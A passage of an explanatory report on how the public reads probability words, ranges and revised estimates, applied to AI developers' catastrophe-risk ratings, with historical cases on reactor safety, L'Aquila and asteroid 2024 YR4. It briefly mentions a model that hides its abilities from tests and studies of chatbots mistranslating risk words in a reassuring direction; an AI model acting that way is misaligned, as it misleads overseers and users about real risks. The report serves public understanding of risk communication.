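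There is some evidence that direction affects behaviour. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which people were less willing to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". But the players had to make a decision, and few people who read about AI risk face a comparable one.

### Severity and politeness

People also interpret a probability word differently depending on the outcome it describes. Budescu and colleagues cite work by Patt and Schrag showing that speakers and listeners interpret such words differently, and that the interpretation varies with the severity of the event. In a study of intelligence analysis that Dhami and Mandel review, people gave words from the lower half of the probability scale higher numbers when the words described a chance of failure than when they described a chance of success. "Unlikely to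 fail" would then suggest a larger chance than "unlikely to succeed."

If the same thing happens with AI, people would attach a higher number to "a low risk of extinction" than to "a low risk of delays". But severe events also tend to be rare, and people may lower the number for that reason. Patt and Schrag themselves speculated that the public would underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. This could happen if people expect speakers to use stronger words when the stakes are high, and discount them accordingly. Extinction is as severe as an outcome can be but has no past cases, so either effect could be stronger.

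Dhami and Mandel note that speakers use probability words for purposes other than informing people, such as breaking bad news gently or protecting their credibility after a wrong prediction. If a surgeon says an operation will "possibly" leave a scar, a patient who suspects the surgeon is being tactful will understand that a scar is certain, not just possible. People have more reason to suspect tact when the news is worse, so the effects of politeness and severity on how they interpret the word can be hard to separate.

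The comparison with AI companies is loose, because a surgeon is sparing one patient's feelings and a company is describing its own product to everybody. A reader who thinks Anthropic's "low" is a tactful understatement will assume a higher number. Another may think a cautious lawyer chose the word because it can never be proved wrong, and infer no number from it. Doctors set a better example in research that Dhami and Mandel describe, where physicians' preference for words over "1 in X" figures weakened when a drug's side effects were more severe. Anthropic gives the public its least precise language where the stakes are highest. It publishes its models' benchmark scores to a tenth of a percentage point but rates the risk of catastrophic sabotage in words, partly because it can measure only the benchmark performance.

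### Experts and chatbots

Experts who work with a scale read it better than the public, though not reliably. For "very unlikely" with high confidence, 42% of the intervals in Kause and colleagues' survey of IPCC authors fell inside the official range, compared with 8% for the Illinois volunteers who could consult the table. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers saw no confidence level and the experts judged some terms without a surrounding sentence. Dhami and Mandel also report that patients take the same words to mean a greater risk than clinicians do. A safety team that finds its own wording clear has therefore learned very little about how the public will read it.

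Many people now get such statements through a chatbot, which may turn a company's number into a word or the reverse. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but their numbers were generally higher. The gap seemed about two percentage points larger on average for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for positive words, but the researchers treat this difference as only suggestive.

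People and the models differed most on the word "possible". People averaged about 37%, but they were split between those who put it near zero and those who put it near 50%. The models averaged about 51%. The human figures date from well before today's chatbots, so some of the gap could come from a change in how people use the words.

When a model chooses the word, its higher numbers instead lead the user to underestimate the probability. For example, the model might call a 25% chance "unlikely" when the user takes "unlikely" to mean 20%. The researchers give the example of a medical assistant that describes side effects as unlikely and reassures a patient more than its own estimate justifies.

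They also tested whether models could translate a number into a probability word and back. On average, GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Several small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than always answering 50. An error of five points hardly matters for a 60% chance of rain, but if a developer puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, the error is 50 times as large as the estimate. The test used whole numbers, so it could not include a risk that small.

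A model's own opinions also affect what number it gives for a probability expression. Petridis and his co-authors describe earlier research by Belem and others, in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it was attached to a statement they believed. People do this too, but much less. Two chatbots could therefore give different numbers for the same sentence about extinction because one rates extinction as more plausible.

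Models are even worse at describing how firm an estimate is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts about subjects such as floods and cancer. They asked the models to pick one of seven likelihood terms like the IPCC's, and one of seven phrases from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The models usually picked the same phrase for a repeated forecast, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the underlying numbers. They did much worse with the certainty phrases, the experiment's closest equivalent to confidence. Supplying the summary figures directly did not fix this. Most of the models were small, so the leading chatbots may do better.

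The same researchers cite a 2025 study by Jackson and others, which found that models were less willing to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Both are true when a frightened person asks about human extinction.

### What this implies for "very low", "low", "not negligible" and "non-zero"

None of these experiments involved AI extinction or a company describing its own product. In the table below, the third column gives what researchers found for the closest phrase they tested, and the last column is inference.

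| Developer's phrase | Closest tested phrase | Finding | What it may mean for AI statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The risk is low" | "The likelihood is low" | Average estimate of 18%, and 86% chose a reason against the event (Juanchich and colleagues) | People may hear a high number and still feel reassured |
| "Very low" | "Very unlikely" | Median of 33% without numbers, the same as for "unlikely" (Budescu and colleagues) | "Very" may add little |
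| "Not negligible" | None | None | It probably directs attention towards the event, but without suggesting a size |
| "Non-zero chance" | "Possible" | Average of 37%, with people split between near zero and near 50% (Petridis and colleagues) | Some people may hear a technicality and others a coin toss |

"The risk is low" could mislead people in two opposite ways at once. If a safety team means 0.1% and a member of the public takes it to mean 18%, that person's estimate is 180 times too high. But the phrase also prompts people to think of reasons why the catastrophe won't happen. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger when the subject is AI. "There is a low risk" would probably direct attention towards the danger instead, but it wouldn't correct the number.

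Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 relied on people noticing that "very" was gone. Among the Illinois volunteers who saw no numbers in the sentences, 64% put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order, even though they judged all the terms in one sitting. Most people who read about Anthropic's rating saw only one version of it. Without a headline saying that the risk had risen, many would probably have understood "low" the same way they had understood "very low".

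The company's older phrase, "very low but not negligible", probably makes readers think of reasons for calm and then doubt some of them. A careful reader may find that balanced, but a journalist short of space can accurately quote either half, and the two halves give opposite impressions of the report.

Kent's rule about "possible" is also useful for checking the warnings. He treated "could" as a synonym for "possible", so he would have allowed Coxon's statement that AI "could kill us all", provided that Coxon had no odds in mind. Christiano's "meaningful risk" is much closer to "serious possibility". It sounds like a probability, but ten colleagues who all agreed with it might each have a different number in mind. Jack Clark's "non-zero chance" also hints at odds without giving any, because people rarely say that a chance is above zero unless they think it is worth worrying about.

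A company could test its proposed risk rating before publishing it, rather than rely on inference from floods and heat waves. Juanchich and her co-authors needed only about 300 people and an online questionnaire to compare four phrases. The company could use a similar questionnaire to find out what number people take from the wording, which event they think it covers, and whether they think the company is worried.

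## Experiments on numbers, ranges and changed estimates

A developer that replaces "low" with a number can give a single figure, a range, or only an upper or lower limit, and it will eventually have to revise the estimate. Psychologists have tested how people react to each of these formats and to revisions, though mostly with lottery tickets, unemployment figures and climate forecasts.

### Words and numbers in decisions

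People could misread a probability word and still make the decision they would have made with the number. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) tested this with real money. Each of 200 people in the UK drew one lottery ticket from each of five urns, and a winning ticket was worth 200 pence. For every urn, 51 people saw the chance of winning as a number, and the other 149 saw a phrase from the IPCC's scale.

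Before learning whether a ticket had won, its owner named the lowest price they would accept for it. They then received a random offer between 0 and 200 pence and sold the ticket if the offer beat their price. Under this rule, people do best by naming what the ticket is worth to them. If they ask for more, they may miss an offer they would have liked, and if they ask for less, they may have to take one they don't want.

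| Chance of winning | Phrase | Average payout | Average price, number group | Average price, phrase group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Exceptionally unlikely | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| 25% | Unlikely | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| 50% | About as likely as not | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| 75% | Likely | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| 99% | Virtually certain | 198p | 173p | 163p |

At probabilities of 50% and above, people who saw phrases valued their tickets less. Misreading could explain this, since they took "likely" to mean 69% on average. Bodenberger and Thommes therefore repeated the comparison using only people who had read each phrase roughly as intended, and matched the groups by age and gender. Those who saw phrases still valued their tickets 14 pence less for "about as likely as not" and 23 pence less for "likely".

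Their explanation is ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer a known chance to an unknown one even when the best guess is the same for both. Someone who correctly guesses that "likely" means 75% still doesn't know that the guess is right, so they face an unknown chance, like the sealed urn in the first section. If this explanation is correct, a company can't fully solve the problem by publishing a glossary.

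The evidence is modest. Before the matching, the differences at 50%, 75% and 99% passed only a weak test of statistical significance, and after it the difference at 99% was no longer significant. Phrases also didn't always make decisions worse. At 50%, the phrase group's average price was closer to the average payout than the number group's.

Most AI estimates are also lower than this. The two groups priced the 1% ticket almost identically. At 25%, the matched gap was 10 pence, but the margin of error included both zero and a gap as large as the one at 75%. The tickets also offered a gain, whereas a catastrophe is a loss, and Bodenberger and Thommes cite research suggesting that ambiguity aversion may apply only to gains that are moderately or highly likely. Their experiment therefore gives developers little reason to expect that people will act differently on a small risk if they see it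 as a number. The better reason to use numbers is still that people misread verbal estimates badly.

Numbers do leave people freer to make up their own minds. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes an experiment about a patient considering a controversial migraine treatment. Nearly everyone who read that there was "some possibility" the treatment would help said they would advise her to try it. Only a third of those who read that this was "quite uncertain" said the same, although people took both phrases to mean about 30 to 35%. Among those who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. The phrases worked as advice, which is a problem for a company that wants to inform people about its own product without steering them.

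### Why small probabilities are hard to judge

In the top row of the table, people wanted about 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning, which pays 2 pence on average. That difference is more striking than any gap between the groups. Raising the chance from 1% to 25% multiplied the average payout by 25 but the number group's price by only 1.3. People who did well on a numeracy test asked for less, though still too much. The design may have confused some participants, because an urn of ten tickets can't contain exactly one winner per hundred. But even someone who assumed that one of the ten tickets would win should have asked for only 20 pence.

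If people barely distinguish 1% from 25% when their own money is at stake, they will probably struggle to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, so a label can influence them a lot. Teigen cites a scale for medical risks, proposed in 1996, on which a risk is "high" above 1% and "low" only below 0.01%. Students and doctors thought "low risk" meant 5 to 10%, at least 500 times the scale's limit. Labels affect people even when the number is given, as people rated complications in 2 out of 1,000 patients as worse when the text called them a high risk than when it called them a low one. A developer that writes "0.2%, a low risk" is therefore adding a judgement to the number.

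Comparisons can make people more sensitive to the size of a risk. Americans who read about one city's earthquake risk worried about as much at 35% as at 45%. Those who saw three cities side by side worried less about the city at 35%, even though its risk had just risen. For much smaller risks, coin flips are a neutral comparison. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of twenty is about 1 in a million. A familiar danger is easier to picture but less neutral. Telling people that a model is less dangerous than driving suggests that they should accept the risk, although drivers choose to drive and a car crash can't end civilisation.

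Risks written as "1 in X" are hard to compare because a bigger X means a smaller risk. If Anthropic had written its range for new biological weapons as 5 to 2,000 in 100,000, instead of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, readers could have seen at a glance that the top is 400 times the bottom.

Dividing a risk into separate routes can also make it look smaller. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in five ways, no two of which can happen together, and each has a 2% chance. The total is 10%, but a reader who sees "2%" five times may think it is much lower. People judge an outcome less likely once they learn the probability of every route to it, which psychologists call the unlikelihood effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that a small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. Most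 readers may therefore judge the total reasonably well, but a developer that publishes the separate probabilities can easily print the total beside them.

### What it costs to admit uncertainty

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, on whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as scientists and officials often fear. The effect depended heavily on how the uncertainty was expressed.

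In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a bare estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third saw the estimate with a vague caveat that "it could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 for the bare estimate, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the caveat. Only the caveat caused a statistically significant drop. The caveat also slightly lowered trust in the people who wrote the report, but the range did not.

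When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, the range did lower trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the caveat. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source. This is not quite a fair test of numbers against words, because only the range told people how far off the estimate might be. Readers had good reason to put less trust in a number that could be wrong by an unknown amount, so the caveat probably did badly because it was vague, and not just because it was in words.

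The researchers then ran a field test on the BBC News website in October 2019, using a live article that reported a rise in UK unemployment to 3.9%. Readers saw either the figure alone, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 participants, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw it alone. Neither the word "estimated" nor the range changed readers' trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The test supports using ranges, but it can't confirm that vague caveats do more harm, because no reader saw one.

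In the third experiment, people who saw the word "estimated" didn't notice any uncertainty, so a developer can't rely on that word to convey low confidence. In the same experiment, a range significantly lowered trust in the number only when it had no central figure. Another reason to include a central figure is that, according to Teigen, people often seem to think every value in a range is equally likely. Someone who reads "1% to 50%" might then settle on about 25%, even if the developer's best estimate is 5%.

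These results may not fully carry over to AI, because nobody can measure the chance of extinction the way a statistics office measures unemployment. AI ranges also tend to be much wider. In the third experiment, unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range was almost 13 times the bottom, and people still trusted the number about as much as before. That is encouraging, but Anthropic's range spans a factor of 400.

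*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger test, run during the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in several countries. The published version reports that reactions to uncertainty varied between countries, so an AI company with a worldwide audience can't assume that British reactions are typical. It also notes earlier research suggesting that people may put less trust in very large ranges.

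A wide range may even make an estimate more credible where people don't expect precision. Teigen reports that people expect precise answers in medicine but not in political forecasting, and that they trusted weather and climate forecasts less when these gave a single number instead of a range. Forecasting extinction by AI is surely closer to political forecasting. A sceptical reader may well find "5% to 20%, most likely about 10%" more credible than "10%".

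### When experts disagree

Uncertainty can also appear as open disagreement, as it does between Hinton and LeCun. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 experiments and found that most of the harmful effects came from presenting uncertainty as conflict among scientists. None of the experiments found a positive effect from disagreement or a negative effect from error ranges and probabilities. Gustafson and Rice had found weaker effects a year earlier in their own experiment with 2,247 Americans, reported in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*. Uncertainty usually made no difference, though disagreement occasionally did small harm.

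More recent evidence casts doubt on this contrast. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined results from 43 articles. Both disagreement and numerical uncertainty made attitudes slightly less favourable, by 0.12 and 0.15 standard deviations respectively, and neither affected credibility. Developers therefore have less reason than they seemed to have in 2020 to think that stating a range is safe but disclosing disagreement is damaging.

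How experts present their disagreement may affect public trust more than the disagreement itself. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes research on how people respond to experts' statements about a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People trusted the source less when half the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. Anthropic could truthfully use the second approach if its staff disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe but agree that the evidence is weak. It could write, "We agree that nobody can estimate this closely, and our own estimates run from 1% to 30%." Leaving out the disagreement to protect trust would be wrong, because a confidence rating partly measures how much experts agree.

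Acknowledging the limits of one's own work also helps. In a study described in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, students who read news articles about cancer research rated scientists as more trustworthy when the scientists acknowledged the limitations of their own findings. Such an admission can give a specific reason for doubt, such as a small sample, while the phrase "could be higher or lower" gives no reason. A developer could similarly write that its tests would miss a model that hides its abilities.

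Financial interests reduce trust. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, a scientist who disputed a claim received an average trust rating of 4.95 without a conflict of interest and 3.96 with one. Having irrelevant rather than relevant expertise lowered the average more, from 5.52 to 3.39. A company's safety team has relevant expertise but also a conflict of interest, so it has reason to let an outside group publish a separate estimate alongside the team's.

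### "More than 10%" and "less than 20%"

A 15% chance is both "more than 10%" and "less than 20%", but people draw different conclusions from the two phrases. *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance* (Hohle and Teigen, 2018) reports three experiments on such single-bound estimates, using climate-related forecasts. Teigen's review describes one about a glacier that might shrink to half its present size. People who read that the chance was "over 30%" mostly gave reasons why the glacier would melt, while those who read that it was "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down.

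People also took the choice between "more than" and "less than" as a clue to what the forecaster believed and whether the forecast was rising or falling. If they react the same way to AI risk estimates, those who read Hubinger's "more than 10%" will think about how extinction could happen, and may suspect that his estimate is rising. If he had 15% in mind, he could also have said "less than 20%", which would have made them think about why extinction won't happen and suggested that his estimate was falling.

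Although "more than 10%" has no upper limit, Teigen argues that people expect a value quite close to 10%, because a speaker with a much higher value in mind would have stated a higher number. By this reasoning, most people would take Hubinger to mean about 11% to 15%. That guess is sensible, but it will be far too low if he chose 10% only because he was sure the risk exceeded it.

"More than" is also more neutral than "less than". In Google News, Teigen found "more than" with percentages of every size, but "less than" mainly with small ones. "More than" can simply mean that the speaker has rounded down, while "less than" usually suggests that somebody expected a higher figure. If a developer describes its risk as "less than 1%", people may hear a rebuttal of a higher estimate, even though the phrase is common with small numbers.

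Giving only an upper or lower limit can even make speakers who agree seem to disagree. Teigen reports that speakers seem to agree more when they both give upper limits or both give lower limits, even if opposite limits would be compatible. If one company put a risk at "more than 5%" and another at "less than 20%", the public might think they disagree when both believe the risk is 10%. Giving both limits would avoid most of these problems.

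### Changing an estimate

People react to the direction of a change as well as to the new figure. The psychologists Sam Maglio and Evan Polman told 76 people on a university campus that scientists saw a 30% chance of climate change driving barn swallows to extinction by 2050. Some heard that the estimate had risen from 20%, some that it had fallen from 40%, and the rest that it had stayed the same. Collins reports in *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making* that extinction felt 36% closer to people who heard about a rise than to those who heard about a fall.

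Such changes can also affect choices. The University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?* describes another of Maglio and Polman's ten studies, in which people at a farmers' market chose between a cheap bottle of wine and a more expensive one with a 15% risk of being spoiled. They were more willing to choose the expensive bottle when its risk had fallen from 20% than when it had risen from 10%.

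Maglio argues that people see momentum in a revision and expect it to continue. Students who read that a scientist had raised the estimated probability of a certain amount of warming from 60% to 70% expected the next estimate to be about 75%. Students who read that the estimate had fallen from 80% to 70% expected the next one to be about 62%.

For a forecast of one fixed event, this is a mistake. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now. Suppose a developer puts the chance of losing control by 2036 at 10% and is waiting for an important test. There is a one-in-four chance that the result will raise the estimate to 25%, and a three-in-four chance that it will lower it to 5%. The average of the possible new estimates is

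(0.25 × 25%) + (0.75 × 5%) = 10%.

The next revision will probably lower the estimate, but the possible rise is larger than the possible fall, so the probability-weighted average of the possible new estimates equals the present one. This holds whether the earlier estimate was 8% or 12%.

Each new Anthropic risk report covers more capable models, so a reader who sees the risk rating go from "very low" to "low" may be right to expect the next models to be riskier still. The company can help readers interpret a change by stating whether it comes from new evidence about the same event, a new method or a new model.

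In *When probabilities change*, Hohle and Teigen (2018) tested how easily people stop seeing a trend in a revised forecast. People still saw a trend when they thought about the reasons for the revision, and even when the two forecasts came from different experts. They stopped seeing one when shown an earlier forecast that broke the pattern, such as 70%, then 60%, then 70%. A developer that publishes only its previous and current estimates therefore encourages people to see a trend. A longer history may correct that impression if the estimate has moved both ways. Anthropic's history would not, because its rating for misalignment has only stayed level or gone up.

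*Trusting an uncertain forecaster* (Løhre, Teigen and Hohle, 2015) found that people trusted an expert who narrowed a forecast range more than one who widened it. This is a problem for AI developers, who may learn from an incident that they know less than they thought. In that case a wider range is the honest response, and the developer should explain what it learned so that people don't mistake the change for incompetence.

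### When the unlikely event happens

Even a well-calibrated forecaster will see some unlikely events happen, and people may then decide that the forecast was wrong. Hohle and Teigen found that this judgement depends on the forecast's history. When the event happened, people thought a forecast that had been lowered from 50% to 40% was less accurate than a single forecast of 40%, although the final forecasts have the same Brier score. People may have been penalising the forecaster for moving in the wrong direction, which is understandable, but a developer that lowers its estimate for good reasons should expect the same treatment if the event then happens.

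The wording also affects how wrong a forecast looks. Teigen describes experiments by Jenkins and Harris with flood forecasts, in which the wording's direction (towards or away from a flood) predicted ratings of correctness and surprise better than whether the probability was high or low. "A flood is unlikely" will therefore probably look more mistaken after a flood than "there is a small chance of a flood", even if both meant 10%. Jenkins and colleagues recommend putting the number before the word, as in "10% (unlikely)", because people tend to keep their own interpretation of a word even when a number follows it.

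Developers are more likely to lose credibility over events much less serious than extinction. Anthropic was still rating the risk of sabotage by its models "very low" when it disclosed the July hacking incidents. The incidents didn't refute the rating, which covers much graver actions, but people who remembered only "very low" could easily have thought they did. A company that also publishes probabilities for lesser incidents can point to those probabilities when one occurs.

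### A public talk on AI risk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how people reacted to a message about AI itself. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". They chose from seven bands, such as 5–20% and 20–40%.

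Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate, calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which sounds like a much bigger change because a median of bands can only move by whole bands. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer twice. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their minds more.

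| Familiarity before the event | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people. The audience was also far from typical, since everyone had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. A sceptical audience might have shifted more, less or in the opposite direction.

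The study had no control group either, such as similar people who answered twice but heard a different talk. The changes may therefore partly reflect answering the same question again, or sensing which answer the speaker hoped for, rather than Soares's arguments. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the possible social pressure, which anonymous answers reduce but don't remove. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and the survey can't show whether the changes lasted.

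People's confidence in their estimates rose as well, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 points among those who had known only a little about the subject. Those who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares interpret this as people updating their beliefs and gaining clarity. They may be right, but an hour of persuasive arguments can make people more confident whether or not the arguments are sound. A developer that gives the public a low-confidence estimate should check that people don't become more confident in it than its own staff are.

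Everyone in the Harvard survey heard the same presentation, so the results can't show which part of it changed people's minds. Gold, the engineer who wants insiders to explain the danger and leave out the percentage, may be right that this would inform people better. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to at least two groups, with one hearing the explanation with the percentage and another hearing the same explanation without it.

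## Past public estimates of rare disasters

Laboratory experiments show how people react to an estimate within minutes, but the public judges a real estimate over months or years, as new evidence and criticism appear and sometimes after the disaster has happened. Three cases show how much the results can vary: an American study of nuclear reactor accidents published in 1975, Italian officials' reassurances before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, and the published probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032.

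### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of how likely reactor accidents were and how many people they would kill. No American commercial reactor had released a significant amount of radioactivity by accident, so there were no past disasters to count. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer of the AEC asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

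The team of 60, under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided each possible accident into steps. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had data on how often pumps and valves fail, so they could calculate the chance of a combination of failures that nobody had seen.

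The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, published the results that October. The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gives these estimates:

| Event | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Accident with 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
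| Accident with 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

According to the summary, the last figure matched the chance of a meteor striking an American population centre and killing 1,000 people. This comparison became the study's best-known result, but people soon repeated it without specifying the kind of accident it covered. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* told viewers that the chance of "a serious nuclear accident" was about equal to the danger from a meteor. Most people would call a core melt serious, and by the study's figures one was 5,000 times as likely as the meteor strike.

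The comparison also left out people who would die of cancer years later, an omission disclosed in a footnote. Elsewhere in the summary, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year causes about 170 extra cancers a year, which comes to 1,700 over ten years. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is about 1 in 10,000 a year, 100 times the meteor figure.

### What the reviewers found

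Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, complained about the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and a big advance. But they could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, and were certain only that its margin of error was too small. A note under the graphs had put that margin at a factor of five either way, which gave a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year.

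One reason was that a single cause can disable several safety systems at once. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that destroys both, the combined risk is about 11 times as high. Lewis and his colleagues thought the study had handled such common causes inadequately. But the study also gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made its estimates too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's numbers were most likely too high.

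The reviewers were harsher about the executive summary, by far the most widely read part. They called it "a poor description of the contents of the report" because it played down the uncertainty and the full consequences of an accident. Lewis told the NRC that the summary had been written as a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been presented as part of the study.

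On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary. In the same policy statement, which its chairman sent to Congress with a covering letter (Hendrie, 1979), the NRC said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. It did not say that reactors were more dangerous than the study had found, and it supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough. The NRC also ordered its staff to send the Lewis report to every known recipient of the study and to attach the criticism to all future copies. Few institutions correct a public estimate this thoroughly, but the correction came more than three years late.

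Four days later, one of the commissioners asked for a brief public statement explaining why the NRC still licensed reactors. Gilinsky expected it to rely heavily on the safety record (*Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, 1979). In February, Hendrie told Congress that the record, about 440 reactor-years of commercial operation, supported the NRC's approach (*Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie*, 1979). But 440 reactor-years without a core melt can show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a melt is below about 1 in 150 per reactor per year. Any lower estimate had to come from the fault trees, and Frank von Hippel, one of the seven reviewers, doubted that fault trees could ever justify high confidence in a figure well below the limit set by experience.

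On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The study's estimate implied about a 2% chance of at least one core melt in 440 reactor-years, or about 10% at the pessimistic end of its range. One accident could not prove the estimate wrong, but it was a good reason to think the true figure was higher.

The NRC had publicised the study's estimate of total risk, which was its least reliable result. The study was more useful on which accidents to worry about. One of its best findings was that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a lot to the risk, but Lewis and his colleagues complained that the NRC had not adjusted its priorities to match. Three Mile Island began with a routine disturbance. A valve then stuck open and leaked coolant, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling.

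### L'Aquila

Small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months in early 2009. A laboratory technician alarmed residents by predicting larger ones from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists considered unproven. On 31 March the government's advisory commission on major risks met in the city. According to the minutes, its experts thought a large earthquake unlikely in the short term but said they could not rule one out.

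Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, said in a television interview that scientists had told him there was no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists don't accept that small shocks make a large one less likely. A swarm of small shocks usually raises the chance of a large one for a while, though the chance stays low. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

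An expert could honestly have told residents that a destructive earthquake the next day was very unlikely, but much more likely than usual. To use invented numbers, the swarm might have raised the daily chance from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000, which is 100 times as high. The low probability is a reason not to evacuate the city, but the increase might persuade someone in an old stone house to sleep elsewhere after a strong tremor, as many local families traditionally did. De Bernardinis said there was "no danger" and did not mention the increase.

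In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors argued that the men had assessed the risk superficially and reassured people, some of whom stayed indoors on the night of the earthquake and died. Many people abroad thought the court had punished scientists for failing to predict the earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

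The first court had treated the scientific estimate and the public reassurance as a joint failure, but the appeal separated them. The two are hard to keep apart when experts give their estimate in a closed meeting and an official speaks for them on television. The officials were also trying to discredit a bad prediction. When officials reject a claim that an earthquake is coming, people can easily think they mean that none will come, much as "the risk is low" can sound like a denial.

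### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Within about a day, automated systems identified a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten civilisation.

The chance of impact passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and the asteroid rose to level 3 on the Torino Scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which coordinates the world's asteroid observers, sent the United Nations its *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025). It gave the probability and date of an impact and the strip of the Earth's surface where the asteroid might land. The European Space Agency (ESA) published its own figures, and Sky at Night Magazine reported the daily changes in the probability at its peak.

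| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.2% / 1.3% | ESA / IAWN |
| 6 February | 1.8% | ESA |
| 18 February | 2.8% / 3.1% | ESA / Sky at Night Magazine |
| 19 February | 1.5% | Sky at Night Magazine |
| 20 February | 0.28% | Sky at Night Magazine |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN |
| 25 February | 0.001% | ESA |

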